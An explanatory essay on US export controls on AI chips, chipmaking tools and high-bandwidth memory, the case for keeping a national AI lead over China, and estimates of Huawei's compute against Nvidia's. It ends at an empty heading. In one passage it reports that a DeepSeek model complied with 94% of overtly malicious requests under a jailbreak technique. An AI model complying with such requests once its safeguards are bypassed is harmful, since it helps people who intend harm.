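# Export Controls and Cyber Operations as Means of Keeping a National Lead in Advanced AI

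## What is a national lead in AI, and why would a government try to slow a rival?

A country has a lead in artificial intelligence when its developers can build or run systems that developers elsewhere cannot yet match. People usually measure the lead in months. For example, if the best Chinese model in October can do what the best American one could do in April, China lags by six months. A government that wants a longer lead can help its own developers, such as with research money or visas for engineers. It can also slow a rival, as the United States has done on a large scale since 2022, mostly through export controls. These are legal rules that forbid firms to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, or require them to get a licence first. A government could also use cyber operations to damage a rival's AI projects. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, because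 no third country has developers as close to the frontier, the highest general capability any model has reached.

### Computing power and the firms that supply it

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with what a user types. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. This is repeated across trillions of fragments. Engineers estimate the amount of computation by assuming six arithmetic operations per weight per fragment. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of text, that comes to 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip that manages 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 475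 years to perform them, while ten thousand such chips working together would need about 17 days.

Running the finished model takes roughly two operations per weight for each fragment it writes, which is trivial for one user but enormous for a hundred million. In the example above, once the model has written 30 trillion fragments for its users, running it has taken as much computation as training it did. Researchers call this computing power compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy post by the American company that makes the Claude models, adds that researchers also need chips to run the experiments that help them find better algorithms.

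The chips come out of a supply chain with very few firms at each step.

| Step | What happens | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits | Nvidia, then AMD, Google and Amazon (all US); Huawei in China |
| Lithography | A machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines |
| Other chipmaking tools | Machines deposit, etch and inspect very thin layers of material | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
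| Fabrication | A factory takes the wafer through hundreds of steps | TSMC (Taiwan), far ahead of Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (US); SMIC in China |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stacked memory feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) |
| Data centre | Operators connect the chips and supply power and cooling | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta (US); Alibaba and ByteDance in China |

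China is weakest at lithography and memory. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength than the deep ultraviolet light of older machines, so it draws finer circuits in one exposure. A factory without it has to expose the same layer several times, which is slow and spoils more chips. Chinese factories have no access to EUV machines, and Anthropic adds that China cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale. The table also shows an American weakness, which is that the EUV machines are Dutch, the leading factories Taiwanese and most of the memory Korean. Washington therefore cannot cut off China's supply by itself. It needs its allies to cooperate, or a legal claim over the American technology inside their products.

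### Leading in what?

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the two countries, including races to innovate, to adopt AI in national security organisations and to adopt it in the economy. To judge export controls, it is enough to distinguish between having better models, having more compute and using AI more widely.

The United States has a large lead over China in computing power but a smaller one in model quality. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet it says the best American models are only "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It attributes this to Chinese developers smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and practising distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.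 Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, put more weight on how easily knowledge spreads. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. They argue that releasing o1 was enough to reveal the most valuable fact, that the approach worked.

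Both explanations are probably right, but they have different consequences for policy, because a government can try to close a smuggling route but can't hide the existence of a public product from competitors. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of an essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, leaves open how easy it is to catch up. It argues that if catching up is easy, the contest is mostly about spreading one's own systems abroad before the rival does, and that if it is hard, there is more reason to guard the frontier.

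The country that leads in wider use may not lead in either of the others. One country may have the best models while its rival puts slightly worse and cheaper ones into more factories, ministries and weapons. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models in this way, though it ranks model capability as the most important front.

### Denial and disruption

A government can slow a rival by denying it inputs such as chips, the machines that make them, high-bandwidth memory, remote access (the use of chips in another country over a network) and the models themselves. It can also disrupt what the rival has already built, for instance with a cyberattack that corrupts a training run or knocks out a data centre's cooling. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* describes a scenario in which China launches limited strikes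 or cyberattacks on American data centres and chip factories. Espionage belongs in neither group, because a spy who copies a model's weights takes information but leaves the original running.

Denial is public and slow. Chips that a rival already owns keep working, so the loss shows only as newer generations fail to arrive. Denial also works through private companies, because an export control is primarily an order to a government's own firms. Those firms hold most of the lead that the government wants to protect. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Disruption is faster, usually secret, and needs no cooperation from industry, but it is an attack on another state's property, and the victim can repair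 the damage and retaliate in kind.

### The case for holding a lead

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, stated the American policy fairly exactly in a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first broad controls on AI chips. The White House published it as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022). He said earlier governments had followed a "sliding scale" and were content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but that this was no longer enough for certain foundational technologies: "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." His examples were advanced logic and memory chips, though people now quote the line as if it were about AI models. The change matters because staying two generations ahead lets the exporter sell better chips as its own improve, and a policy of maximum lead makes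 no such allowance.

Military advantage is the most straightforward reason to want so large a lead. Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence, plan logistics and pick out targets. Anthropic argues that a new capability can reach the field in weeks, and cites its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software and chains them into attacks. Selected partners got the model in April 2026, and it helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the example is a concrete case in which a few months' head start would be worth having. It doesn't show that the same holds for tanks or submarines. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that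 opposes the controls, finds it hard to imagine a lead of six or nine months in chips deciding a real war between the United States and China.

A more ambitious argument starts from AI systems that do AI research. If better models speed up the making of still better ones, a small lead might become decisive. Suppose two countries follow the same curve of progress, one six months behind the other. The lag stays at six months whatever the shape of the curve, but faster progress widens the gap in capability. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is 2.8, and if it doubles every month, it is 64. For the lag itself to grow, the follower has to progress more slowly, which a shortage of chips could cause. Anthropic claims that more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, which get more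 out of the same compute. On that view, a country short of chips falls further behind each year.

Arbel and Tokson reply that returns diminish. Under the known scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources spent on training it, each equal improvement requires multiplying the compute. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the final bottlenecks, so that a competitor catches up soon after its own systems begin to improve themselves. This is a fair objection to the idea of a runaway lead from software alone. But if hardware is the bottleneck, the ability to withhold it is valuable, which strengthens the case for chip controls. Arbel and Tokson's own examples of leads that lasted for decades are stealth aircraft and EUV lithography.

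Their account of what "decisive" would involve is more convincing. A temporary advantage becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to conquer the rival, wreck its capacity for AI research or threaten it into submission. Many Chinese nuclear systems are not on any network, so even a very capable AI might be unable to disable them. A rival that feared any of these outcomes might also strike first.

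The remaining reason is safety. A developer with a close competitor has reason to skip tests, and a government with a close rival has reason to avoid regulating. Anthropic therefore wants democracies to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, the year by which it expects AI to transform economies and the balance of power. It also says that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models.

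The argument is weakest where it assumes that a country with a lead will use the time it gains. A two-year lead over China does not reduce competition among American developers, who, according to Arbel and Tokson, change places on the leaderboards every month. The American government has also shown little wish to use the lead to be more cautious. Arbel and Tokson cite Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who held that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems whose behaviour departs somewhat from what people intend. A lead does not by itself commit the leader to a slower pace, though some proposals would.

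Anthropic also has money at stake. It competes with Chinese developers, and the measures it recommends, tighter chip controls and action against distillation, would weaken those competitors. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang calls the controls futile, wants to sell more chips to China. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but the companies' estimates of how well controls work are worth checking against independent ones.

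### Is there a finish line?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and compares the contest to the race to the Moon. Few of the more careful advocates of controls talk this way. Anthropic's post says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and Sullivan (2026) writes in *The Tech High Ground* that the contest "has no end date". The disagreement is therefore over what a country should lead in and how much a temporary lead is worth.

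Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the most developed sceptical answer. He classes AI as a general-purpose technology, which nearly every sector can use, like electricity or the computer. Such a technology raises a country's productivity only after firms across the economy have adopted it, and adoption depends on complementary inventions and large numbers of ordinary engineers. In *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the South China Morning Post, he says that electrification lifted American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo. He concludes that because long-run growth underpins national power, the country that spreads the technology best comes out ahead, whoever invented it. In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), his RAND paper on what Washington should do about this, he calls the contest a "diffusion marathon".

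Ding draws his evidence from three industrial revolutions, and Japan is the most telling case. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), he says that in the late twentieth century Japanese productivity kept pace with American productivity in the industries that made information technology, but fell far behind in the industries that used it. Japan did not overtake the United States, despite its celebrated electronics firms. Ding sees the same error in American chip controls, which he thinks aim to monopolise innovation even though adoption has historically mattered more.

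The theory gives a less settled result for China. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) split the indicators of a 2020 global innovation index into two groups. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to the United States' 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States. Those figures predate ChatGPT. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also argues that deployment decides power, but it concludes that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in ports, power grids and hospitals.

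The argument against chip controls also has a gap, because adopting AI takes compute too. Every firm that uses AI has to run a model somewhere, so a chip shortage can slow both the training of new models and the spread of AI through the Chinese economy, though it slows the spread less where small, cheap models are good enough.

Ding limits the claim. He told the senators that his testimony applied less to military power and control of supply chains, where a focus on who innovates first may be right. In separate work with Allan Dafoe, *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding argues that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but late, and favour the side with the stronger industrial base. Electricity, their main case, fits that pattern, but a model that finds software flaws fits it badly because its owner can put it to use within weeks. Sullivan's 2026 essay draws on both sides of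 the debate, citing Ding on the need to spread inventions through the economy and calling any relaxation of the chip controls a voluntary surrender of a decisive advantage.

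## What do the American chip controls forbid, and how have they changed?

The chip controls that Sullivan wants to keep are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act allows the Commerce Department to list sensitive goods and require a licence before anyone exports them, ships them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that writes and enforces the rules, does not have to publish a draft and wait for comments, so it can put a rule into effect on the day it publishes it and undo it just as quickly.

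### How the law reaches a chip

The Commerce Control List assigns a code to each product it covers. AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Each entry sets technical limits, and a chip that exceeds them needs a licence for some destinations. BIS reviews licence applications under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. When newspapers report that Washington has banned a chip, they usually mean that it needs a licence and that applications face a presumption of denial. An administration can therefore reopen sales by changing the review policy without changing the list.

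The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence, even goods that other firms in the same country can buy freely. Its weakness is that it doesn't include newly founded companies.

Neither list would achieve much if American law stopped at the border, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and could make chips for Chinese designers too. BIS deals with this through foreign direct product rules, which apply American law to some products made abroad. The product must be going to a specified destination or buyer. It must also have been made directly with specified American software or technology, or in a plant that depends on equipment made with them. Suppose a Chinese firm designs a chip above the limits and sends the design to TSMC. No American company takes part and the chip never enters the United States, but TSMC's factory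 runs on American machines, so TSMC needs a licence from Washington to deliver the order. TSMC has good reason to comply, because BIS could otherwise cut off its supply of those machines and their spare parts.

The controls also cover people. Since October 2022, American citizens, residents and companies have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they supply no American goods or technology.

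### The first limits, and how Nvidia designed around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put all of this into one package, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS said it acted because China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and plan military operations, as well as to track its own citizens. Earlier controls had mostly applied to exporters who knew that a buyer would put the goods to a forbidden use. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which shares technology between companies and the armed forces, made that hard to know, so BIS restricted sales to the whole country. It also widened the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, four of which had been listed because of supercomputers that American officials linked to nuclear explosives work.

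Under the 2022 limits, a chip needed a licence if its speed, in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, reached 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The second condition made sense because training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly swap results. But a chip that missed either threshold needed no licence. Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip of the time, scored 4,992 and exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the newer H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800.

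The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Companies had objected that hardly anyone could understand the 2022 rule, that cautious firms would stop legal exports, and that foreign suppliers would take the business. BIS denied that the rule was so obscure but simplified the calculation. It refused to allow a long notice period, arguing that six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The new rule also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and, to catch diversion, many more countries. For most other buyers outside countries under an American arms embargo, BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of approval.

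### Working out whether a chip needs a licence

The 2023 rule dropped the condition on links between chips and relied on two numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Multiplying by bit length stops a maker from getting a more favourable figure by choosing a different number format. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same either way. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

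The limits are as follows.

- A chip falls in the upper band if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.
- It falls in a lower band, with somewhat lighter procedures, if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92.

The controls also limit performance density because a buyer could otherwise order many small chips, each with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, and join them. A maker can still get under the density limit by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but then each unit of computing costs more.

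| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP (the row above × 16) | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Chip area, mm² | 814 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 3,350 | 4,800 | 4,000 |
| Needs a licence for China under the 2023 limits | Yes | Yes | No |

Nvidia plainly designed the H20 to stay under the rule's limits. Its TPP is 32 points below the lower band, and its density is 2.9, just below the 3.2 at which the rule would have covered it anyway. Nvidia kept the silicon the same size as the H100's but gave up most of the arithmetic performance. The rule set no limit on memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

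Fast memory matters most when a chip is running a finished model, because the chip has to fetch every weight from memory to write each fragment of text. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the H20 can fetch them all in 17.5 milliseconds, which limits it to about 57 fragments a second for a single user. The H100 needs about 21 milliseconds, which limits it to about 48. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes the H20 only about half a millisecond, so its slow processor hardly matters when it serves one user.

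Processor speed matters more as users are added, because the chip can fetch the weights once and apply them to everybody's text. On the same simplified figures, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100's at about 295. Long conversations make memory speed more important again, since the chip has to fetch stored results for each of them separately. In training, which handles enormous batches, the H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100. The H20, which the limits allowed, was therefore poor for training but good for running models, particularly models that write at length before they answer. BIS had set those limits when training was the main concern.

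### Machines and memory

The 2022 rule also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that produce advanced chips, because a ban on buying chips would do little in the long run if China could make its own. For processors, "advanced" meant the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, with similar limits for memory. Factories in China that belong to American or allied companies, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, could still apply for licences, which were decided case by case.

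For this to work, Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan to impose similar controls, because their toolmakers could otherwise have taken much of the business that American toolmakers lost. Both did so in 2023, after months of American pressure. In July Japan began to require licences for exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, without naming China. The Dutch had kept ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China since 2019, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and in 2023 they extended the curbs to its best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

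That left the rest of the DUV range open, and Chinese factories bought heavily. The Hindustan Times reports that they accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. It also gives an estimate that Chinese factories now own at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's AI chips. The controls kept the best machines out of China, but they also gave Chinese factories a reason to buy as many of the next best as they could before the rules tightened again.

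In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the 3A090 entry, with a limit of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of memory stack. Every stack then in production exceeded that limit. A foreign direct product rule extended the control to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. The reasoning was that a Chinese company able to make a fast processor would still need foreign memory to supply it with data. The control was well targeted at Chinese chipmaking, but it came more than two years after the first chip controls, and Chinese firms had been stockpiling Samsung's memory for months. It also did not cover the H20, because the limit applied to memory sold separately and not to memory already packaged with a processor.

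In the same package, BIS extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The United States granted the exemption in return for their cooperation, and two years later Congress argued largely over whether to keep it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. At the time, most of the world could buy American AI chips with few restrictions. The rule would have required a licence or an exemption for advanced chips almost everywhere. Eighteen close allies would have had nearly free access, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would have stayed shut out. Most others, including India, Switzerland and the Gulf states, would have had a national quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) up to 2027,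 or about 50,000 H100s, with more for companies that met American security standards. The rule also covered some model weights.

Biden's officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States or allied countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the rule the fullest expression of the idea that whoever controls chips controls AI. The main objection, from Nvidia and many countries in the middle group, was that quotas would insult friendly governments and push them towards Chinese suppliers.

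The Trump administration agreed, and in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. BIS cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier. The administration later began to promote sales abroad of complete American systems, including both chips and software.

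BIS withdrew the rule without putting a comparable system in its place. The quotas were crude, but they gave officials a way to notice when a small country imported far more chips than it could plausibly use. Later measures, such as a November 2026 Commerce Department rule on Chinese access to overseas data centres, deal with only part of this problem.

### The H20: stopped, then sold

In April 2025 BIS restricted the H20 by writing to Nvidia rather than by changing the 2023 limits. The letter required a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or the same capacity to exchange data with other chips. BIS cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and it let BIS act in days. Nvidia, which had designed the H20 to comply with the published limits, wrote off billions of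 dollars' worth of inventory and orders.

In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, objected that the H20 was better at running models than its ranking suggested. The figures above support their objection when a chip serves a few users at once, where the H20 beats even the H100. With hundreds of users, the H100 is far ahead.

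The government also wanted a share of the revenue. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed to hand over 15% of revenue from AI chips sold in China. The arrangement raised a legal question because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. The plan was not final in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*.

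### The B30A refused, the H200 cleared

Nvidia had by then prepared a successor, the B30A, a cut-down version of its Blackwell generation. The Decoder reports that the White House refused the chip in November 2025, after earlier hints that it might allow a Blackwell chip 30 to 50% weaker than the original. The refusal is easier to understand given an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the B30A was more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best available chip, so clusters of B30As could have trained large models. CBS News attributes the withholding of Blackwell chips in general to concern about military uses of AI.

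Huang answered that China "will win" the AI race. He argued that cheap electricity lets Chinese firms run less efficient domestic chips at tolerable cost, and that they face less restrictive rules. If he is right about the electricity, the controls hurt American sellers more than they hurt Chinese buyers. His argument is stronger for running models than for training them, because extra power is less able to make up for a shortage of chips in training.

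A month later, on 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, but it has more than six times the TPP of the H20 and over three times the threshold for the 2023 rule's upper band.

Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes a shift in Washington's thinking from denial to "managed access". Officials had come to believe that outright bans were speeding up China's work on its own chips. They reasoned that if Chinese firms could buy good American chips one generation behind the best, they would have less reason to switch to Chinese ones, and the United States would keep its lead. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made a similar case in the bureau's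 announcement of the new terms, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This approach is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

The terms appeared on 15 January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 stayed on the control list. What changed was the review policy for exports to China, from a presumption of denial to a case-by-case review, on these main conditions:

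- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well inside both limits, and the MI325X, at a TPP of about 20,900, only just fits.
- The seller's exports of that chip to China come to no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers, measured in TPP.
- The sale does not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
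- No military or intelligence user gets the chips, either directly or by remote access, and the seller gives BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other places.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment, on American soil.

The memory limit is new, and it would restrict a future chip designed on the same principle as the H20 if its memory were fast enough. The cap of one half is looser than it sounds because it is based on all shipments to American customers since the chip went on sale. If American customers had bought 1.8 million H200s, Nvidia could send 900,000 to China, possibly while the Americans were replacing theirs.

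Sending the chips through the United States allows the government to tax them as well as have them tested. The rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from American territory, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments from anywhere else. TSMC's chips therefore have to go from Taiwan to an American laboratory before they go to China, and the government collects a 25% import duty when they arrive there from Taiwan. Taxing imports avoids the constitutional problem with the 15% plan.

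*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, an Institute for Security and Technology memo by Tang and Tran (2026), makes the strongest case against these terms. They cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would produce in 2026. Washington has few means of checking that the conditions are met once the chips are in China, where a buyer can pass the chips on or hide behind a shell company. They also doubt that the sales would keep China dependent on American chips, since Beijing was already telling firms to buy domestic ones.

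That last objection is hard to answer because managed access works only if the buyer's government lets its companies stay dependent, and Beijing has shown little sign of allowing that. According to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. It stopped shipping them in November without explaining why.

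Chatham House complained in April that so many reversals left allies such as the Netherlands and Taiwan unable to plan. Tang and Tran find that the American government has not decided whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. Without a settled aim, one can defend each decision on its own terms but cannot say whether the policy as a whole is succeeding.

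### What Congress wants

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before anyone could sell them to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, and that it was dropped from the annual defence bill. In 2026 supporters of tighter controls tried to use the defence bill again to pass three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips after sale. By November all three were in the Senate's version, and the White House had commented on them without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

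The bills were close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports that the leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to keep them in the final defence package. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks sponsors with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also includes provisions against Chinese firms remotely using advanced chips abroad. The ban would change little at first, because the administration already withholds those chips. But a president who changed his mind about Blackwell, as Trump did about the H20, would have to go back to Congress.

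The MATCH Act would go further and give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to adopt limits on chipmaking equipment comparable to the American ones (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines under certain conditions. The bill covers most of the DUV machines that the Dutch still let ASML sell. An earlier version would in effect have stopped toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. Negotiators softened this, so toolmakers such as ASML would instead need American permission to service them.

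The case for the bill rests on the DUV figures, which show that China is making AI chips on machines the existing controls don't cover. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) reports opposition from the Dutch foreign ministry, which told Politico that controls reaching into other countries were "unacceptable between partners". Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complained that Washington wanted to stop European firms from selling machines to China while letting American firms sell AI chips there. The Hindustan Times argues that the bill would also hurt industries outside AI, because the same machines make ordinary chips for cars and consumer electronics, and China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips. It also warns that ASML's Chinese revenue, 19% of the total in the first nine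 months of 2026, helps pay for the research that keeps the company ahead.

A former congressman, writing in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), opposes all three bills and cites a precedent. In 1998, after reports that American firms had helped China with its rockets, he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. The parallel is imperfect because satellite makers could find other suppliers for most components, while only ASML makes EUV machines. It is closer for DUV machines, which Nikon in Japan also makes and Chinese firms are trying to make.

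## How much computing power do the controls keep from China?

The argument in Congress is partly about how many AI chips China can make. If Chinese factories could soon make most of the chips China needs, tighter rules would cost American and Dutch companies sales and achieve little. Analysts usually compare Nvidia with Huawei, which sells more AI chips than any other Chinese company, to judge how close China is to replacing American chips. It is harder to estimate how many chips the controls keep out, because that depends on what Chinese firms would have bought without them.

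In December 2025, just after Trump announced the H200 sales, McGuire compared Huawei's AI computing power with Nvidia's in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He wants to keep the controls, but he chose assumptions that favour their opponents. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimates), two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, their total computing power would equal only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage would fall despite the fivefold rise in Huawei's output because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times by late 2027.

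### From a wafer to a percentage

To estimate how much computing power a factory's chips provide, an analyst multiplies the number of silicon wafers the factory processes by the number of dies, the pieces that do the computing, on each wafer. Some dies have defects, so the analyst then multiplies by the yield, the share that work. The factory packages the working dies with memory, and the analyst multiplies the number of finished chips by the speed of each.

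Yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, 70% of dies work when they are the size of a phone processor (137 mm²), but only 12% work at 800 mm² with the same defect density. The same calculation gives about 18% at 665 mm² and 35% at 400 mm².

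Huawei has used those last two sizes. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm², and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². McGuire noticed that the newer chip was slower on paper and suspected that Huawei was struggling to make good chips in China. Epoch AI's explanation fits that suspicion. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, which had made them for a shell company, whereas the 950 relies much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. Huawei probably accepted a slower chip to get more working chips from each wafer.

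McGuire's figure for 2026 can be reproduced with simple arithmetic. He splits the two million Huawei chips equally between the 910C, which has about 80% of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), and the 950, which has about half. That makes 1.3 million H100 equivalents. He also says that three million H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, would be about 9% of Nvidia's production that year, so he must expect Nvidia to make about 33 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's 1.3 million would be 3.9% of that.

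Epoch AI made a newer estimate in 2026 by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source and which chips that memory would fit.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Speed (H100 = 1) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
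| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | about 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, which puts Huawei's share at just under 4%, or 6% at the extreme of the uncertainty range. The two estimates agree on the share, although Epoch AI expects both companies to produce less than they do in McGuire's high case.

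These speeds are theoretical. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers got only 60% of an H100's performance from the 910C, compared with 80% on paper. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which often matters more than computing speed for running models. Epoch AI guesses that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. It also has half the bandwidth, so the two would offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, which makes up for some of the weakness of each chip, but it hasn't published the figures needed to tell how much.

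### Why memory is the bottleneck

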